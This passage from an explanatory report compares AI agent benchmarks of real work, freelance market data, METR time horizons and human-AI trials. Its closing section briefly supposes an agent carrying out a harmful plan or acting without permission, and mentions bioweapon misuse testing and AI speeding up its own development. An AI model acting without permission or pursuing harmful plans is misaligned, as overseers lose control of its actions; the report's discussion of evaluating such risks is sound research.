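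An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $7 in healthcare and $11 in finance, far less than paying a professional for the 14 to 17 hours that such a task would take on average. The main obstacle to using the model is identifying the quarter of its reports that are correct, since the rest may be just as well presented.

### What best accounts for the spread

| Collection | Source of tasks | Human time or size | Output | Files provided | Grading | Top scores |
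|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects | 29 hours | Mostly video, design and 3D models | Only those needed | People compare with a professional's work | 2.5% (October 2025), 15.8% (July 2026) |
| SWE-Lancer | Past Upwork jobs | Up to $32,000 | Code, or a choice of proposal | Project code | Tests, or the manager's real choice | 26.2% engineering, 44.9% management (February 2025) |
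| UpBench | Past Upwork jobs | Small jobs | Text, spreadsheets, code and designs | Job post and attachments | Freelancers, all required criteria | 39.8% (November 2025) |
| GDPval | Professionals, from their own work | 7 hours | Mostly office documents | Usually one or none | Professionals compare blind with human work | 47.6% (2025), 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Professionals, with revisions to make tasks harder for AI | 2 hours | Mostly short answers | 166, mostly irrelevant | AI, all criteria (about 4) | 24.0% (January 2026), 68.6% (September 2026, revised version) |
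| DAYJOB | Professionals | 14 to 17 hours | Memos, notes and spreadsheets | 20 to 26, some irrelevant | AI, all criteria (about 50) | 24.7% healthcare, 23.9% finance (September 2026) |

In February 2026, scores were 30% on tasks that take people two hours, 74% on seven-hour tasks and 4% on 29-hour projects, so the time a person needs doesn't explain them. Whether somebody once paid for the work doesn't matter much either, as the contrast between UpBench and the Remote Labor Index shows.

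The type of output required best explains the Remote Labor Index's very low scores. Its judges and GDPval's graders answer nearly the same question, whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, so the grading rule can't explain most of the 70-point gap between the two benchmarks. But GDPval mostly requires documents, which agents can write and reread easily, while the index mostly requires images, video and 3D models, which agents have trouble making and checking. The length of the index's projects could also contribute, although agents did no worse on its longer projects than on its shorter ones.

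The collections of office work differ most in how much the prompt explains and how many mistakes the grading allows. In GDPval, the brief is detailed and an imperfect document can still win, whereas in DAYJOB the request is vague and a single omission means failure. Relaxing DAYJOB's rule to 90% of the criteria raises the top score from about 24% to 60%, so strict grading could explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks' scores, at least for the best agent. The median agent still passes only 6% to 10% of attempts under the relaxed rule, so DAYJOB's tasks must also be harder.

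*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which gives partial credit, supports the view that clutter and vagueness matter too. Its 130 tasks are built around duties that workers said in a survey they would like to hand over to AI. GDPval's task for reporters is to edit an article from a packet of sources that someone has already assembled. The JobBench version requires the agent to compare several years of water-quality data with federal guidance, find the places that exceeded the limits and then prepare the story. The best agent in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9%, while GDPval scores were above 70%.

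JobBench also suggests that the scaffold is a smaller factor. GPT-5.2 scored 34.3%, 30.5% and 27.6% in three scaffolds. That spread of about seven points can change a ranking, but it is much smaller than the gap between 4% and 74%.

Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these effects contributes to the gap, so their shares are a matter of judgment. Surge AI could measure them by giving agents the same DAYJOB tasks with only the relevant files, and then again with a detailed brief. It could also have professionals compare the agents' reports with human ones, as in GDPval.

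### How well benchmarks cover real jobs

Agent benchmarks also neglect largely digital fields other than management. Wang and colleagues estimate that 70% of legal work is digital, but only 0.3% of the benchmark tasks they analyzed are legal tasks. For architecture and engineering, the figures are 71% and 0.7%.

They also measured each benchmark's coverage, meaning the share of job families and skills that appear in at least one of its tasks. Together, the 43 benchmarks they studied cover 13 of 23 job families (56.5%). GDPval alone covers 47.8%, although the analysis included only its 220 public tasks. SWE-Lancer covers 8.7%. The Remote Labor Index covers 21.7%, but this figure comes from only nine public projects and probably understates the full set's coverage.

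Coverage is a generous measure because one task is enough to count a whole job family as covered. By the same measure, the benchmarks cover 85.4% of skills, but they concentrate on getting information and working with computers. Few involve dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job. This is partly because the single-prompt format gives an agent nobody to negotiate with and no angry customer to calm.

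APEX-Agents and DAYJOB, which were not among the 43, fill some of the gaps, especially in law, finance and healthcare, but not the gap in dealing with people. DAYJOB instructs the agent not to ask for clarification, though a colleague given a 49-word request would often ask for it.

### The freelance market as a check

If agents could do a large share of freelance work, clients should be buying less of it, at least in some fields. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, looked for such changes by comparing job postings on Upwork with a sample of about 37,000 ChatGPT conversations. They work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in the result.

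Content writing shows the clearest decline. It made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations, but its share of Upwork postings fell from about 1.8% in the first half of 2025 to 1.3% in the first half of 2026. Video and animation made up 1.0% of the conversations, and its share of postings rose from 8.6% to 10.0%. This pattern roughly matches the Remote Labor Index, which excluded content writing because it was too easy for AI. Agents still fail most of the multimedia projects in that index.

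The wider pattern is weaker. Chin and colleagues compared 63 categories of work between early 2023 and late 2025. In 43 of them, demand moved as expected if people were replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, meaning that categories relatively common in ChatGPT lost share on Upwork or relatively uncommon ones gained it. About half would fit if there were no relationship. The other 20 moved the opposite way. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, web development lost two percentage points while mobile development gained slightly more than two, although AI can write code for both.

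These are shares of postings, so a category can gain share while its number of jobs falls. The data also don't show why a posting disappeared. The client might have used ChatGPT, hired someone elsewhere or dropped the project. Chin and colleagues describe the changes but don't claim that AI caused them.

Demand can shift a lot even if agents can't complete whole projects. Suppose a shop used to pay a freelancer $300 for a product video, including $100 for the script. The owner now writes the script with ChatGPT and posts a $200 job for the video alone. An agent given the original project would have failed because of the video, so its automation rate would be zero, but the freelancer has still lost a third of the income.

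AI can also lead clients to spend more on freelance work. If AI helps the freelancer make a video in half the time and the price falls from $200 to $120, the owner might order two and spend $240. Chin and colleagues suggest that something like this could explain why projects that require AI skills or tools, or involve improving AI output, are larger. Their fixed-price budgets were 52% higher than those of other jobs posted in the same field and month. On hourly contracts, clients offered only about 1.5% more per hour but bought 41% more hours.

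That comparison shows that clients pay people for many hours of work on projects that involve AI. Some of those hours go into improving what an AI produced, which tests of unaided agents can't measure. The comparison doesn't show that AI made any particular project grow, because clients who want AI work may have already planned bigger projects.

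## Human-assisted trials and autonomous evaluations as evidence of capability

An autonomous evaluation gives an agent a task and scores what it produces. With the tasks and grader fixed, the score depends on the model and its scaffold. The result of a trial with people, such as METR's, also depends on how fast the person is without AI, how well they write prompts, how carefully they check the output and whether they use AI at the right moments. Lobentanzer makes a similar distinction between short, self-contained tasks, which estimate what a tool can do when it needs little context, and field trials, which estimate net productivity once checking and integration are counted.

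Results from human-assisted trials and autonomous evaluations don't set limits on each other. An agent whose work nobody would accept can still save time, as the draft in the charity example did for the freelancer. A more capable agent can also be less helpful to the person working with it. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which raising an AI's standalone accuracy could make the human-AI team less effective, because people found it harder to predict what a very complex model would do.

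### When an AI attempt pays off

A simple model shows how the two kinds of result come apart. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes by hand. An AI attempt costs her c minutes of prompting and review, and it succeeds with probability p. If it fails, she does the whole task herself from scratch. Her expected time with AI is c + (1 − p) × T, so the change in completion time is

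S = c/T − p

AI saves time only if p is greater than c/T.

| Time by hand (T) | Cost of an attempt (c) | Chance of success (p) | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.4 | +10% |
| 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.8 | −55% |
| 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 0.6 | +7% |
| 120 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.4 | −15% |

An autonomous evaluation measures only p. The first and last rows have the same p and c, but AI slows down the person who would take one hour without it and speeds up the person who would take two. In the third row, the agent succeeds more than half the time, but using it still makes the person slower.

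If she knew p and c, she would do the task by hand whenever c/T was larger than p. Having AI available could therefore slow her down on average only if she misjudged p or c, or wanted something other than speed. The model also assumes that her review catches every failure. If she skips the review, c falls and she appears to work faster until someone finds the mistakes.

### Partial successes and parallel agents

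Many failed attempts leave something usable. Let q be the chance of a partial success, and r the time needed to repair it as a share of T. Then

S = c/T − p − q × (1 − r)

Suppose half of the failures in the first row of the table are drafts that she can repair in 30 minutes, so q is 0.3 and r is 0.5. The 10% slowdown then becomes a 5% time saving. METR's staff estimated repair times for agents' patches, and their averages implied an r of a little over one half. But r can exceed 1, because it is hard to know in advance how long somebody else's bug will take to find. If repairing the same drafts takes 20% longer than starting over, the slowdown grows from 10% to 16%.

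Running agents in parallel changes c or p, depending on how people do it. If she can work on another task during the 18 of the 30 minutes she would spend waiting, the attempt takes 12 minutes of her time, and S goes from +10% to −20%.

She could also have three agents attempt the same task. If each has a 40% chance of success and their failures are unrelated, at least one succeeds 78% of the time. With a test suite that reliably picks out a good attempt, she still spends 30 minutes prompting and reading, and S is −28%. Without the test suite, she has to read the attempts until she finds one that works. If the prompt takes 10 minutes and each reading takes 20, her average time prompting and reading rises to 49 minutes and S is about +4%.

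Real failures are correlated, however. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help mainly with the tasks where results were mixed, so even a large number would hardly raise the agent's success rate above two thirds, whereas three independent attempts with a 50% chance each would reach 88%.

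### How METR calculates a time horizon

The chance of success also depends on how hard the tasks are, which makes scores from different benchmarks difficult to compare. METR's time horizon replaces the score with a length of task, measured in human working time. METR pays professionals to do the tasks in its suite, most of which involve software, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a task typically gets about four human attempts, and for 29% of the 228 tasks METR relies on an expert's figure because it has no valid timings. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

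log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, α reflects the agent's ability, and β describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half, is 2^(α/β).

Suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon and β is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. The curve then predicts a 35% chance of success on a two-hour task. The predicted success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and 98% only on tasks of about 40 seconds. This is one reason why people can't necessarily hand over all their one-hour tasks to such an agent. METR (2026) notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot. METR's task suite is far too small to measure horizons at 99%.

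Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon also isn't the time an agent spends working. It applies to only one kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, and puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The measure doesn't work for some collections of tasks. Length and success were unrelated on the Remote Labor Index, and METR points out that on SWE-Lancer the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it.

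### The trend is firmer than the numbers

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates how uncertain individual horizon estimates are. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly every task in the suite. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

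The growth rate of AI time horizons is much more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis took failed human attempts into account, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all tasks equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect it.

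Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that AI time horizons have grown exponentially, but they show that a doubling can represent different amounts of improvement at different points on the scale. They estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises again. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

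### METR's November 2026 update

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks by expanding its suite, and published the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than any in the old suite and some that are more open-ended. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate they would grow tenfold in a year, compared with three- or fourfold at the earlier rate of one doubling every six or seven months.

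Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI evaluations, was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended work and welcomed the attempt to test it.

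These results make a single time horizon harder to interpret. A model can apparently do a week of programming if a computer can check the result, and still fail to design one useful test for the people who evaluate it. Both abilities matter for AI research, but the time horizon mostly reflects the ability to do work that a computer can check.

### Long horizons and a slowdown in the same year

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that appeared most often in METR's recordings of developers at work, had a horizon of around 50 minutes in early 2025. The issues in that trial took about two hours on average. On the illustrative curve above, an agent with that horizon would complete about 32% of two-hour tasks.

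That estimate is too generous, because two hours is how long the issue takes a maintainer. METR bases its task times on people who have never seen the project, whom it compares to new hires or outside contractors. If a newcomer would have needed six hours for the same issue, the agent's chance of success falls to about 15%. In the break-even model, AI would then cause a 19% slowdown if each attempt took about 41 minutes of the developer's time. These numbers are too rough to explain what happened in the trial, but they show that the measured horizon and slowdown don't conflict.

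Two other differences support the same conclusion. METR's suite consists of clean, automatically scored tasks, and its agents did worse on messy tasks and when people judged the work as a whole. The developers also had to spend time prompting and reviewing, which an autonomous test doesn't count. METR therefore warns against converting horizons directly into speedups. That conversion would require knowing how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves when an agent with a given horizon helps with a task of a given length. Doubling the horizon wouldn't halve that time, because even if the agent needed help half as often, its mistakes would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

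### Evidence from real work as a guide to economic effects

Becker and colleagues ran their trial because they thought the gap between a benchmark score and its practical meaning was too large. The argument for field evidence is that employers pay for finished work, and a field trial counts everything needed to finish it. Benchmarks also have the problem that anything a computer can grade can become a training task. METR notes that a fair benchmark therefore has to be more realistic than AI companies' training environments, which is hard to achieve.

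Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar case from records of agents working inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimated METR-style horizons for recent models from their scores on an index of many benchmarks, then compared them with the length of task that the companies' agents completed 80% of the time. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those from Google's. For the best model as of September 1, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's records and 9 minutes in Google's.

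Some of this striking difference comes from how the comparison was made. OpenAI's task lengths again reflect the speed of insiders, though correcting for that by a factor of ten would still leave a large gap. The choice of an 80% success threshold matters more. If 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate are impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a file, it has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. Naam answers this objection in an addendum. Impossible tasks would help explain why OpenAI's records imply a horizon of two to four hours at 50% success and only minutes at 80%.

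The records support Naam's claim that benchmark horizons overstate what agents reliably do at work, but they can't show how much time the agents save because there was no control group.

### Why trials can lag behind what agents do alone

Trials with people are slower than autonomous evaluations. METR needs one or two weeks to evaluate a new model on its suite, whereas about five months passed between the first data in its 2025 trial and publication. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2.6 in five months. Trials that depend on people working without AI have also become harder to run, and METR expects the bias from developers and tasks missing from the sample to get worse as models improve.

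Even a fast and unbiased human-assisted trial would miss some of what agents can do. Suppose an agent can complete a task without help, but its user stops it halfway or rewrites the result to suit her taste. The trial records how long she took, including any time spent interrupting or rewriting, and not whether the agent could have finished alone. An autonomous evaluation with good elicitation would reveal that ability. This matters most for abilities that few people have learned to use yet, because people change their habits more slowly than models change.

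Early results are an advantage only if they are accurate, and autonomous tests can err in both directions. They overstate an agent's usefulness when the grader misses faults or the tasks are unusually tidy, but they can also understate it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests for dangerous uses, such as help with designing a biological weapon, in effect examine a person and an AI together. Testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the danger, because a person can supply the steps the model gets wrong.

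### Centaur evaluations

Some researchers conclude that people and AI should normally be tested as a team. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call tests in which people and AI solve tasks together "centaur evaluations." They argue that such tests can be harder and more realistic, and can measure qualities such as helpfulness that have no meaning without a user. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that exam-style benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once scores get very high.

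The other part is about what companies build. Developers improve whatever a benchmark rewards, so benchmarks that pit AI against people encourage products that replace people. Kulveit and colleagues share this concern and note that most benchmarks reward a confident answer even where a good colleague would ask a question. This concern may be a good reason to run centaur evaluations, but it does not make their results more accurate evidence about current models.

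Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that trials with people cost too much by proposing three tiers of testing: cheap automated tests for basic screening, simulated users for product development, and real participants only for systems close to release. They would also keep tests of AI alone. Self-driving cars, for example, need such tests even though they share the road with human drivers.

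The weak point is the simulated users, who, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, probably show too little of people's biases and tiredness. A simulation whose developers judged the tool correctly would have missed the over-optimism that real developers showed in METR's first trial. Using real participants doesn't remove every difficulty. Selection effects undermined METR's second trial, which was effectively a centaur evaluation.

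A benchmark can avoid some of this if its tasks call for cooperation. *CentaurEval* (2025), a set of programming tasks, includes only problems that current agents rarely solve alone and that people would solve inefficiently by hand. This makes the value of working together easy to see. But the benchmark can't show how common such tasks are in ordinary jobs, and each new generation of agents will be able to do some of them without help.

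### Which evidence suits which decision

The time horizon is hard to replace for forecasting AI's abilities. Its growth rate holds up under reanalysis, it covers models since 2019, and new measurements can quickly prove a forecast wrong, as happened to Cotra. It is less suited to predicting effects on the economy. Naam found that between June and October 2026 the 80% horizon in OpenAI's records grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart implied, though five months is a short period. Predictions about horizons of months or years are even less reliable. METR's earlier suite had no tasks that involve working with a person over many exchanges, which is how people carry out most projects of that length. A "three-year horizon" could describe an AI that needs a manager's regular feedback or one that needs none.

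A manager deciding whether to buy AI tools needs to know c, p and T for the firm's own staff and tasks. Published trials give a rough idea at best, since the result can switch from a gain to a loss, or the reverse, depending on the worker's experience. A trial inside the firm is more relevant but will be noisy. With 246 issues, METR's trial could reliably detect only a change of about 25% or more, and most teams would have fewer issues to test.

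Replacing a worker is a different decision, which requires testing the agent alone against the employer's own standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports such a test at Epoch AI. Six models attempted real tasks from the organization's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, so a manager who relied on the index would have been misled. These models might still be worth using as assistants, which only requires p to exceed c/T.

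Judging risk requires other kinds of evidence, depending on the danger. To find out whether an agent could carry out a harmful plan by itself, evaluators need autonomous tests with strong elicitation. A slowdown among busy maintainers offers little reassurance about this danger, because it reflects the time spent supervising an agent, and an agent acting without permission has no supervisor. To assess misuse, evaluators need to compare people with AI to people without it. Like productivity researchers, safety researchers call this difference "uplift", but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the word conflates separate questions. In safety research it usually means added capability that might create a risk, whereas productivity studies use it for any measurable gain in output.

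Neither a trial nor a time horizon can establish whether AI is dangerously speeding up its own development. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for this, a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. Based on METR's assessment, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. Even a flawless trial showing that AI made Anthropic's researchers twice as fast would not prove that the threshold had been met, because by the formula Kwa used, doubling their speed without adding computing power would make research only about 46% faster.
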